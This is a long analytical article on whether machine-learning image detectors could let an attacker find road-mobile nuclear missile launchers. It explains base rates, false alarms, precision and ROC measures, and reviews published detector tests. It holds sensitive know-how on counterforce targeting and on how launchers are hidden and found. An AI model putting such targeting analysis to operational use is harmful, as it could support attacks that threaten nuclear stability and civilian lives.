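# Machine Learning and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles: Base Rates, False Alarms and the Disarming Strike

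## Why nuclear missiles are put on trucks, and what it takes to find them

A mobile launcher (also called a transporter-erector-launcher, or TEL) is a truck that carries a ballistic missile, raises it upright and fires it. Russia, China and North Korea keep nuclear missiles on such trucks because an enemy cannot aim at a missile without knowing where it is. Machine learning, in which computers learn to recognise things from examples, now lets a state search satellite and drone images far faster than people could. Strategists disagree about how much mobility still protects the launchers.

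### Why a state hides its missiles

The older way to protect a land-based missile is to put it in a silo, a concrete-lined shaft with a heavy lid. A silo resists blast, but it can't move, so an enemy can photograph it from orbit, measure its position and assign a warhead to it years in advance. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, attributes the spread of mobile nuclear missiles since the 1990s to this weakness.

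The owner wants a secure second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons that would survive an attack to hit back. The attacker may want either a disarming strike or damage limitation. A disarming strike is a first strike that aims to destroy so much of an enemy's nuclear force that it cannot retaliate unacceptably. In damage limitation, the attacker hits nuclear forces to reduce the harm they can do, and accepts that some will get through. Loss (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, a paper from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that a disarming strike must destroy practically the whole arsenal, since even one working warhead could do unacceptable damage. By that standard, a disarming strike that missed a few trucks would fail, while a damage-limiting strike that missed them could still succeed.

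Trucks are also cheap. Submarines can hide too, but they take years to build, and 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) judges North Korea's current submarines far too noisy to escape American and South Korean hunters in wartime. For North Korea, adding launchers mostly means building more big trucks, each with one to six missiles. China is building both about 350 new silos and several new bases for road-mobile launchers.

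### From garrison to launch site

In peacetime the launchers mostly sit in garages at a garrison, a fixed base that is easy to find. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, count garages to estimate how many DF-41 intercontinental missile launchers China has. A launcher in its garage may not be ready to fire a nuclear weapon, because China is thought to store nearly all its warheads separately. Before a nuclear launch, special units have to bring the warheads and crews have to mount them.

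When tension rises, the launchers disperse, which means they drive out with support vehicles to patrol areas, often at night. Army Recognition, a defence news site, described a Russian exercise in Siberia in December 2025 involving crews of the Yars, Russia's main mobile intercontinental missile. The crews practised moving at night, relocating quickly between field positions and scattering whole battalions, while drones watched the routes. Russia has also given at least five of its mobile missile divisions a laser called Peresvet to cover their manoeuvres. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, think one of its purposes may be to blind spy satellites.

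Between moves, a launcher waits at a hide site, in a tunnel or shed, among trees, or under a net. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that Yars crews also rehearse camouflage and the defence of convoys against saboteurs. China relies heavily on tunnels in its mountain regions.

To fire, the crew drives to a launch site, usually on firm, level ground, determines the truck's exact position (often by satellite navigation) and raises the missile. Some sites are prepared in advance. In March 2022, for example, about 24 launchers for the DF-26, a Chinese intermediate-range missile, exercised on a string of pads along a valley road. A solid-fuelled missile can be launched quickly, but a liquid-fuelled one may first need propellant from other trucks, which make the group larger and easier to spot. After the launch the truck drives off, perhaps to reload.

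Analysts describe a six-stage Chinese alert sequence in which mobile units get the order to enter their launch sites only at the fifth stage and the order to fire at the sixth. A searcher who waits for activity at launch sites therefore has very little time.

Whether an attack would catch the launchers at home matters even more. The essayist pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that a strike without warning is the easiest, since garrisoned launchers are stationary and nobody has to search for them. Kristensen and colleagues, in their notebook on China, argue that a nuclear attack would more likely follow a period of rising tension, which leaves time to arm and disperse. I find no reason in the record to treat an attack without warning as the normal case, but a defender cannot ignore the possibility. The Foreign Policy Research Institute report held that no country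 had ever carried out a full dispersal, and warned that dispersing could provoke the very attack it is meant to guard against.

### How many launchers, and over how much ground

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) publishes the most widely used estimates for Russia and China. The figures for North Korea are poorer. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives numbers for older missile types but none for launchers of intercontinental missiles.

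| Country | Road-mobile intercontinental launchers | Main shorter-range mobile launchers that can fire nuclear missiles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 198 (180 Yars, 18 Topol-M) | 156 Iskander-M | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| China | 132 (104 DF-31A/AG, 28 DF-41), plus an unknown number of the new DF-61 | about 300 DF-26, of which perhaps a third have a nuclear role | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
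| North Korea | no launcher estimate; at least 10 missiles | over 200, short- and medium-range | 38 North |

These numbers are uncertain. Russia has released no treaty data on its strategic launchers since September 2022, and the New START treaty, which required such data, expired in February 2026. North Korea's total is probably growing. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korean truck plant exposed as missile launcher factory*, found that a plant Kim Jong Un had presented as a maker of cargo trucks is building launch vehicles for short-range nuclear missiles.

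Governments do not publish the size of the areas their launchers would use in a war, so only rough bounds are available. START I, the American-Soviet treaty of 1991, confined road-mobile intercontinental launchers in peacetime to restricted areas of at most five square kilometres each, and capped the deployment area around a base at 125,000 square kilometres. The treaty lapsed in 2009, and no treaty now sets such a limit. All of North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, much of it mountain. In China, the brigades of Base 61, one of six regional missile commands, are spread over five provinces with a combined area of roughly 700,000 square kilometres, though garrison locations are little guide to how far the launchers would travel.

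A large launcher is about 20 metres long and 3 metres wide. An area of 125,000 square kilometres contains about two billion plots of that size. Heavy trucks need roads and firm ground, which greatly reduces the number of possible locations, but the searcher still starts with an enormous number of places that hold no launcher.

### What the sensors show

Optical satellites photograph the ground, and the detail they capture depends on ground resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that the American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites with half-metre resolution, which return to a given target about six times a day on average, and more than 150 smaller satellites that photograph the whole Earth daily at 4 metres. A launcher fills about 40 pixels by 6 at half a metre, enough to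 show its outline, but is only a streak about five pixels long at 4 metres. The cameras cannot see inside tunnels, and they need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they get in about 30 percent of all hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American bomber and submarine bases and found that all four were visible at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. A computer combines the echoes the satellite collects along its path into an image as sharp as one from a far longer antenna. Metal vehicles tend to appear as clusters of bright points whose pattern changes with the viewing angle, which makes a SAR image harder to read than a photograph. The Finnish company ICEYE flies 85-kilogram SAR satellites with resolution as fine as 0.25 metres. A radar gets its finest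 detail by holding the beam on one small spot, and its images are much coarser when it scans a wide area, so the sharpest mode is most useful when searchers already have an idea where to look.

Moving-target radar, also called GMTI, uses the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the reflecting object moves, to distinguish moving vehicles from the ground around them. It gives a vehicle's position and speed but little about its shape. A launcher on the road appears as one moving dot among the traffic, and it disappears when it stops. The method is hard to use from orbit because the satellite's own speed produces a far larger shift than the truck's. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite nevertheless detected passenger cars moving at 8 kilometres an hour. Aircraft have carried such radars since the 1990s, but they cannot fly over an adversary's territory in peacetime, and air defences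 threaten them in war.

A single radar can be built to switch between the two modes, so in principle it could follow a launcher as it drives and image it when it parks. Other satellites locate radio transmitters. An intercepted signal or the flash of a launch can serve as a cue, meaning outside information about where to look.

### From scores to flags

These satellites collect more than any staff of analysts could examine closely, so an image detector screens what they collect. The detector is a program, now usually a neural network, that engineers train on many images in which people have marked the launchers. It gives each patch of a new image a score, say between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the patch resembles the marked examples. The operator picks a threshold, and the program flags every patch that scores above it, while the rest go unexamined.

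Suppose a scene contains four launchers and one tanker truck. The detector gives the launchers scores of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the tanker 0.7. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three launchers and the tanker. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.75, the detector no longer flags the tanker, but it also misses the launcher that scored 0.6. At 0.2 it flags all four launchers and the tanker, and in a larger scene it would probably flag many other objects too. Moving the threshold trades missed launchers against false alarms, and only a better detector or better images can reduce both.

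The detector's recall is the share of real launchers it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of other things it flags, which some testers count per patch and others per square kilometre. The tanker in the example is a confuser, an ordinary object that looks like a target to the sensor. The chance that a patch holds a launcher depends on the base rate (how common launchers are in the area searched) as well as the score, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90 percent chance. Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be launchers, also depends on the base rate.

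### From finding a launcher to hitting it

A flag is an early step in a longer chain, and the attacker has to get through all of it:

1. Search the ground where launchers might be, with cues to narrow it down.
2. Detect candidates in the images.
3. Identify them, which means telling launchers from confusers and from decoys, objects that the defender has placed to draw attention or fire.
4. Fix each launcher's position accurately enough for a weapon.
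5. Keep custody of it, that is, know without a break where this particular launcher is as it moves.
6. Decide to attack, and assign a weapon.
7. Deliver the weapon before the launcher leaves or fires.
8. Check the result, and start again if the launcher survived.

A launcher can move away or fire while the attacker completes the later steps. By pimpale's estimate, a submarine close to the coast could land a missile on an inland target in under ten minutes. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 7 kilometres in ten minutes. In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, umpires told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes, and the commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. In a disarming strike, the attacker must complete all the steps against nearly every launcher at about the same moment, because destroying one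 warns the crews of the others.

Some analysts think better sensors and AI are ending concealment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute report predicts that many sensors working together, directed by AI, will make mobile missiles trackable, and the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that concealment is eroding. Others, including Loss, Fetter and Sankaran, doubt that an attacker could trust such a system enough to base a first strike on it, because image recognition has technical limits and the defender has many ways to hide and disguise its missiles and to deceive the attacker.

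## How rare targets turn an accurate detector into a source of false alarms

One reason to doubt such a search is that even a very good detector can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Launchers are so rare in the area an attacker has to cover that a tiny error rate on everything else is enough to cause this. Searching less ground and looking twice both help, but how much depends on what causes the false alarms.

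### From recall to precision

Suppose a detector examines N patches of ground, where the base rate of launchers is p. If its recall is r and its false-alarm rate per patch is f, it raises N × p × r true flags and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to a detector. People often confuse recall with precision, but precision can be close to zero even when recall is close to one.

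The rule is easier to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives:

true flags / false flags = p / (1 − p) × r / f

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that a flagged patch holds a launcher. They equal the prior odds, p / (1 − p), which are the odds before the detector examines the patch, times the likelihood ratio, r / f. If one patch in 101 holds a launcher, the prior odds are 1 to 100. A detector with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises them to 1 to 2, so a third of its flags are correct.

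Bayes' rule can also be used in reverse to find the likelihood ratio needed for a chosen precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) does this for the scores that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial. At a base rate of 3 percent, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half its flags to be right, but published estimates for current tools are roughly 2 to 6. At a base rate of 1 percent, it needs 99. The required ratio grows almost in inverse proportion to the base rate, and launchers are thousands of times rarer among patches of ground than violent re-arrests are among defendants.

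### A hundred launchers in ten million patches

This example uses round numbers that describe no particular country. An attacker searches 100,000 square kilometres, somewhat less than the area of North Korea, for 100 launchers parked in the open. A program cuts the images into 10 million patches of 100 by 100 metres, so one patch in 100,000 holds a launcher. The detector has a recall of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per patch.

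Suppose a detector scans 10 million image patches, 100 of which contain a launcher. It flags 95 of the launchers, but it also flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,900 patches, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Only 95 of about 10,095 flags are correct, a precision of about 1 percent. A flag raises the odds that a patch contains a launcher 950-fold, but only from 1:99,999 to about 1:105.

To reach 90 percent precision at the same recall, the detector could raise only 10 or 11 false alarms across all 10 million patches, or about one per million. That is a thousandth of the rate in the example. Even for half the flags to be right, the rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

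The patch size is arbitrary, and changing it changes the base rate. Counting launchers and false alarms per square kilometre avoids this. The example has 0.001 launchers and 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre. For 90 percent precision, the detector could produce only about one false alarm per 10,000 square kilometres. Readers can compare that rate with the false-alarm rates in published detector tests.

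A detector this imprecise is still useful because it shrinks the area that needs a closer look from 100,000 square kilometres to about 101. Checking every flag at one minute each would take about 168 hours of work, which 168 analysts could do in one hour. But launchers can move within that hour, and the next full set of images would bring about 10,000 more false flags.

### The base-rate fallacy in other fields

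The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the prior odds. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic account of how it affects detectors. It begins with a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

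Axelsson then turns to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. In his example, the network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000, twice that of the launcher example. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of them, the share is 58 percent. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion, and Axelsson expects that nobody will care when the alarm goes off. He concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits how well such a system performs, and that one should judge the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects.

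He also shows that an alarm is almost always right when it stays silent. The same holds in the launcher example, where only 5 of the nearly 10 million unflagged patches hold a launcher, or about one in two million. But an attacker planning a disarming strike would still have missed five launchers.

Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests and found that several detectors raised between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms, though some, including systems that look for known attack patterns, came close to meeting it. He cautioned that proving detectors could never meet the requirement would take as much work as showing that they do.

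Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found machine learning only nominally better, with false-alarm rates mostly around one in 100 and rarely as low as one in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a field trial of a program that looks for malicious commands. The program raised far more false alarms than its builders expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate. They chose to have people sift through the false alarms because suppressing them risked missing real attacks.

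People searching for signals from other civilisations can make the same mistake. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an example with 10 artificial signals among a million and a detector that errs 0.1 percent of the time, the same base rate and false-alarm rate as in the launcher example. A searcher who forgot the base rate would be 99.9 percent sure that a detected signal was artificial, when the right figure is about 1 percent. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the same warning about machine learning that inspects images of structures for damage. Error rates from computer security are a poor guide to what a detector can achieve on satellite images, but the same arithmetic applies.

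### Measures that hide the problem

Accuracy, the share of all patches that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading here. The detector in the example is 99.9 percent accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99.999 percent accurate, because its only errors would be the 100 launchers it missed.

Test sets can also mislead by overrepresenting launchers. On 1,000 patches with launchers and 1,000 without, this detector would raise 950 true flags and one false one, for a precision of 99.9 percent. In the field, its precision is about 1 percent. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends measuring precision and recall for rare threats, but warns that both can mislead when the rare class is more common in the test set than in the real world.

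*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows the effect with 20 items and a classifier that has a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. Precision is 0.6 when 10 of the items are real targets but falls to 0.33 when only 5 are, while accuracy stays at 0.6.

Their main complaint concerns the ROC curve, a standard chart that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. People often summarize it by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Each axis is a rate within one class, so the curve looks the same however rare the targets are. On a chart 10 centimetres wide, the example's false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent lies a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge, and the rate needed for 90 percent precision lies a thousand times closer. If straight lines join each of these two points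 to the corners of the chart, the areas are 0.9745 and 0.9750. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, yet 1 percent of the first detector's alarms are correct, compared with 90 percent of the second's.

A precision-recall curve shows the gap directly because it plots precision. Its baseline changes with the base rate. A detector that guessed at random would have a precision of 0.5 on a balanced test and 0.00001 in the launcher search.

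Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defend the ROC curve. In their simulations, a single point on the curve gives a precision of 0.87 when one item in 10 is a target and 0.39 when one in 100 is. They argue that nothing is hidden, since anyone who knows the base rate can compute precision from the curve. They also argue that a measure independent of the base rate is better for comparing detectors tested on different data. For rare targets, they advise looking only at the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is low.

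They are right about the mathematics, and their advice suits a launcher search if the curve is cut off at a low enough false-alarm rate. In their simulations they kept the part of the curve up to a rate of 10 percent, which would mean a million false flags in the example. Axelsson ended one of his charts at a rate of one in 10,000 to make the useful region visible. A published ROC curve with no detail below a rate of one in 1,000 can't show whether a detector would work for this purpose.

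The area under the precision-recall curve also has a flaw that matters here. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that it rewards fixing mistakes among high-scoring items more than among low-scoring ones. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, whatever the base rate. In a disarming strike, a half-hidden launcher with a low score matters as much as one in plain view, so a detector chosen by this measure could be the wrong one.

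All these measures also assume that the rates from a test hold in the field. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force targeting program trained on views of a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers switched to nearly vertical views of several missiles, the program was correct about 25 percent of the time, while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent.

### Searching less ground

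A real search would concentrate on roads, because heavy trucks need them. Suppose the area in the example has 20,000 kilometres of road that can carry a launcher, and that all 100 launchers stay within 50 metres of those roads. That strip covers 2,000 square kilometres, or 200,000 patches. The base rate rises fiftyfold, to one in 2,000. The same detector now raises 95 true flags and 200 false ones, so its precision is 32 percent.

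Intelligence about hide sites could raise precision further. If the attacker knows 1,000 sites of four patches each, and every launcher is parked at one of them, the detector raises about 4 false flags and precision reaches 96 percent.

These gains disappear if the launchers are elsewhere. Suppose 30 of them use sites the attacker has never identified. The detector then flags about 67 of the other 70, and a third of the force escapes. Precision is still 94 percent, so the attacker cannot tell from it that launchers were missed. Nets and sheds at the hide sites would lower recall further.

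The calculation for roads also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1 percent, which is doubtful. That figure is an average over the whole area, and forest and farmland probably contribute little to it, since tankers, cranes and long trailers are on the roads. Narrowing the search raises precision only to the extent that the excluded ground was producing false alarms. If all 10,000 false alarms came from vehicles and equipment along the roads, searching only the roads would remove none of them, and precision would stay at about 1 percent. The prior odds would rise by a factor of 50, but the likelihood ratio would fall by the same factor. If half the false alarms came from the roads, precision would be about 2 percent.

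A cue can narrow the search much further, but only for a short time. Suppose an intercepted radio signal fixes the position of one launcher just as it drives away at 40 kilometres an hour. A minute and a half later, the launcher is within one kilometre of that point. That circle contains about 314 patches, and a flag there would be right about 75 percent of the time. After ten minutes, the circle contains about 14,000 patches, and a flag would be right about 6 percent of the time. Roads would restrict the launcher to part of the circle, but other trucks would again be a complication.

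### Looking twice

Another remedy is to look again at every flagged patch and keep only the flags that the second look confirms. Suppose the second look has the same error rates as the first, whether or not the first look was right. It confirms 95 percent of the 95 launchers, or about 90, and wrongly confirms 0.1 percent of the 10,000 false alarms, or 10. Precision rises from 1 percent to 90 percent, but the search misses about five more launchers. These figures assume that no launcher moves between the two looks.

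Mobility Engineering Technology's *Study Uses AI to Estimate Unexploded Bombs from Vietnam War* describes a real two-stage search for bomb craters. The first stage found 157 of the 177 craters a person had identified, along with 1,142 false positives. The second stage compared shape, colour, texture and size. It eliminated 96 percent of the false positives and lost five real craters, raising precision from 12 percent to about 77 percent. The second stage multiplied the odds by about 24, far less than the 950 of an independent second look in the example. Applied to the launchers, a factor of 24 would lift precision from 1 percent to about 19 percent, though launchers, unlike craters, can move and be disguised.

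The independence assumption is the weak point. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026), which models allied states voting on whether to retaliate, gives the general formula for requiring some number of independent signals to agree. If each of n signals is wrong with probability q, the chance that at least k are wrong together is the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signals out of n. In the launcher example, requiring two of three independent looks to agree would catch 99 launchers with about 30 false alarms. Aambø adds that independence is highly unlikely among real allies, who share intelligence and influence one another. Two looks at the same parked tanker are even less independent.

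Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms are lookalikes that set off the detector every time. That is one patch in 10,000, and each might be a tanker in a lay-by or a long shed beside a track. The second look flags all 1,000 again, plus 9 of the other 9,000. About 90 true flags remain, so precision is 8 percent, compared with 90 percent if the errors were independent. Further looks of the same kind do not help, because even a detector that found every launcher would have 100 true flags against 1,000 false ones, a precision of 9 percent. Decoys would add to the lookalikes.

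A detector's errors can be far from independent, as a pipeline alarm shows. Bublin (2019), in *Machine Learning For Distributed Acoustic Sensors*, trained classifiers to recognise the sound of excavators in a fibre-optic cable laid beside the pipe. The best one sorted 99.86 percent of one-second recordings correctly. But a 40-kilometre cable acts as about 10,000 separate sensors, and the operator wanted at most one false alarm a month. If the remaining 0.14 percent were all independent false alarms, four detections in a row at one spot would meet that target. Bublin needed 90, and a deep neural network shortened the delay only about sixfold. Repeated errors may not explain the whole gap, because he was also trying to catch nearly every excavator, but such a gap is what one would expect if farm machines and road traffic set off the classifier for minutes at a time.

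A second sensor of a different kind can avoid repeating the first one's mistakes. Radar might reject a shed that fools a camera. If the second sensor confirmed only one in ten of the 1,000 lookalikes, precision would be about 45 percent, and at one in a hundred it would be about 83 percent. An attacker who had watched the area for years could also list the lookalikes that never move and ignore them. This is the best argument that many sensors working together will make mobile missiles findable, and its strength depends on how often different sensors make the same mistake. Assuming that errors are random won't show how often that happens. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which measures base-rate errors in a dataset built from a working detector's own flags, notes that correction methods that assume random errors do not deal with base-rate errors.

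The searcher can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues for such waiting rules in computer security, where responding to every alarm costs too much and ignoring alarms makes the detector worthless. But the longer the searcher waits, the more time a launcher has to leave.

### Moving the threshold

The number of launchers that a stricter threshold misses depends on how the scores are distributed. The table covers the same 100 launchers and 10 million patches. It assumes that launcher scores and all other scores follow bell curves of equal width, set so that the second row matches the example.

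| False-alarm rate per patch | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85 | 15 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 68 | 32 | 100 | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 51 | 10 | 83% |

At the strictest setting, most flags are correct, but the detector misses half the launchers. Finding the other half might be enough for damage limitation, but not for a disarming strike. Real detectors could do worse than the one in the table, because objects that resemble launchers score high and stay flagged when the threshold rises.

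Rescaling the scores doesn't avoid the trade-off. Pollanen proves that adjusting the scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio at every threshold unchanged. An engineer can correct a misleading score of 0.9 to 0.01, but if the threshold is rescaled to match, the detector will flag the same patches as before.

Several looks at a loose threshold can work better than one look at a strict threshold if their errors are independent. With the threshold set at one false alarm in 100, counting only the patches flagged on all three of three looks would keep about 98 of the 100 launchers and only 10 false alarms. The first look would flag about 100,000 patches, so the attacker would need enough sensors to re-examine them all before the launchers moved.

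Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, argue that training data forces the same choice between missed launchers and false alarms. Photographs of launchers are much scarcer than photographs of commercial trucks, so training a detector for accuracy pushes it toward classifying doubtful launchers as trucks. Adding artificial launcher images would correct this, they write, but the detector would then flag more trucks as launchers. They conclude that some error is unavoidable and that near-perfect detection is out of reach.

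The imbalance is a smaller obstacle than they suggest, because an operator can offset a bias towards misses by lowering the threshold. Scarce data does more harm when it leaves the detector unable to tell launchers from trucks at any threshold. Image recognition has also improved since their article appeared in 2019. An irreducible error could be one false alarm per thousand patches or one per million, and they don't establish which.

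## Tests of image detectors on missile sites and vehicles

Published tests have measured the errors of image detectors, but none measured how well they find nuclear missile launchers. The closest test is a search for air-defence sites in China. Most of the others use pictures of ordinary vehicles, and nearly every picture contains a target.

### Missile sites in south-east China

China fires many of its surface-to-air (anti-aircraft) missiles from trucks at fixed sites, where the launch pads are typically about 65 metres apart. A team at the University of Missouri searched about 90,000 square kilometres of China's south-east coast for these sites. The area has 16 known sites, including two that the team found in its first search.

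*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 search by Marcum and colleagues. A neural network scanned satellite images at one-metre resolution, and a program merged neighbouring flags into about 2,100 candidate locations, covering about 135 square kilometres, or 1/660 of the search area. The candidates included all 16 missile sites, so precision was about 0.8 percent. People reviewed the candidates in about 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than searching all the images by eye. That is little more than a second per candidate, so most of the false alarms must have been easy to dismiss.

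In 2020 Cannaday and colleagues trained a newer network on 101 sites elsewhere in China. Their examples of ground without a site were places five kilometres north, south, east and west of each one. On held-out examples, a fifth of which showed a site, the network had a recall of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.25 percent. They then cut the search area into 19.7 million overlapping windows. At that false-alarm rate, the network would have wrongly flagged about 49,000 of them, but with a strict threshold it flagged 2,079, which merged into 354 candidates. The candidates included all 16 sites and 338 false alarms.

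A real site has equipment that a lookalike usually lacks. The team therefore trained separate networks to recognise launch pads, missiles, launchers and groups of launchers in half-metre-resolution images, and ran them on a 640-metre square around each candidate. A small neural network then combined the amounts of each detected near the centre.

| Method | Sites found (of 16) | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per km² |
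|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | 16 | about 2,084 | 0.8% | 0.023 |
| 2020 network | 16 | 338 | 4.5% | 0.0038 |
| 2020 network plus equipment detectors, set to keep every site | 16 | 39 | 29% | 0.00043 |
| 2020 network plus equipment detectors, set for the best balance | 15 | 11 | 58% | 0.00012 |

The rates in the last column are based on a search area of 90,000 square kilometres. Cannaday and colleagues give rates about a fifth lower, which imply an area closer to 110,000.

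The bottom row amounts to one false alarm per 8,200 square kilometres, close to the rate of about one per 10,000 that the launcher example needed for 90 percent precision. If a launcher detector did equally well, a search of 100,000 square kilometres containing 100 launchers would produce about 94 true flags and 12 false ones.

The detector probably would not do as well at finding trucks. The team tried more than 200 combinations of features and methods and scored them all on the same 16 sites, so the best result is partly due to luck. A missile site is also much easier to find than a truck, because it fills a window about 300 metres wide, stays in place, and has pads that are visible even when empty.

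The Missouri team's detector for air-defence launchers found 99.7 percent of the launchers in test images and raised a false alarm on 0.6 percent of the other windows. More than half of the test examples were launchers, so precision was above 99 percent. At the same rates, the 10 million patches in the launcher example would produce about 62,000 false flags and a precision of 0.16 percent. A full scan would raise even more false flags, because the detector's windows were only 32 metres wide and it would need ten times as many of them. The team avoided this problem by running the detector only where the site detector had already raised a flag, but a missile truck parked in a wood has no pads around it for the site detector to flag.

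### Excavators and graders

The Missouri team removed false alarms by looking for more evidence around each detection. Engineers can also reduce them by training the detector on objects it mistakes for targets, as Pritt (2020) did with construction machinery in *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery*. He used xView, a public set of about 1,000 satellite images with 0.3-metre resolution and some 600,000 labelled objects.

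Pritt trained a network to tell excavators from random patches of the images, then slid it across whole scenes. It found 50 of 56 excavators and raised 12 false alarms, a precision of 81 percent. Many of the false alarms were ground graders, soil-levelling machines that look much like excavators from above. He then retrained the network with graders as a separate class. Although xView has only 83 labelled graders, precision rose to 91 percent and recall from 89 to 95 percent, which implies about five false alarms instead of 12.

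Excavators were common in these scenes, one of which was a large airport construction site. If excavators had been a thousand times rarer on the same ground, precision would have been 0.4 percent before retraining and 1 percent after. Retraining cut false alarms by more than half, but the launcher example required a thousandfold cut.

Still, an attacker could repeat the exercise many times. Ordinary trucks are on the roads every day, so it can collect images of every tanker that sets off the detector in peacetime and add them to the training set. Images of launchers in their wartime hiding places are much harder to get.

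### Radar images of vehicles

MSTAR has been the standard test of vehicle recognition in SAR images for more than 25 years. American defence agencies collected its images of ten military vehicles in the 1990s. Current networks identify the vehicle correctly about 99 percent of the time. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a modern network on the remaining thin border of ground. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same background, so a network can score well by recognising the ground.

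*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from radar images that a drone took of 40 types of civilian cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles in a city, a factory, a woodland and two kinds of open ground. When training and test images came from the same mix of scenes, the best network named the type correctly 96 percent of the time. Ten networks trained on the open ground and tested in the city, factory and woodland were right only 13 to 34 percent of the time. In a related test, networks had to locate each vehicle as well as name it, and the best score fell from 95.5 to 37.2 out of 100.

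Some changes did much less damage, and a network trained on one radar frequency band still scored 89 percent on another. Changes of viewing angle were nearly as harmful as new scenes. Networks trained only on images of vehicles taken at a shallow angle of 15 degrees scored 43 percent at best on images taken at steeper angles.

Shaya investigated why scores fell in new scenes. A network scored 22.8 percent on whole images and 30.8 percent when everything but the vehicle was blanked out, so the unfamiliar background had caused some of its errors. But 30.8 percent is still very low, so most of the loss must come from changes in how the vehicles themselves appear. Trees and buildings can hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes to it.

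Shaya also tested what happens when the training library has gaps. The network had training images of 30 vehicle types at both a shallow and a steep angle, but only shallow images of the other ten. It correctly identified just 9 percent of the steep test images of those ten types, down from 22 percent when it had no steep training images of any type. It labeled about 90 percent of them as one of the types it had seen at the steep angle. A new launcher that has appeared in only a few photographs could likewise be mistaken for a familiar truck, with nothing in the output to alert the analyst. Because the satellite's viewing angle is always known, Shaya proposes that software send an image to a person whenever the library has no similar view of a candidate vehicle.

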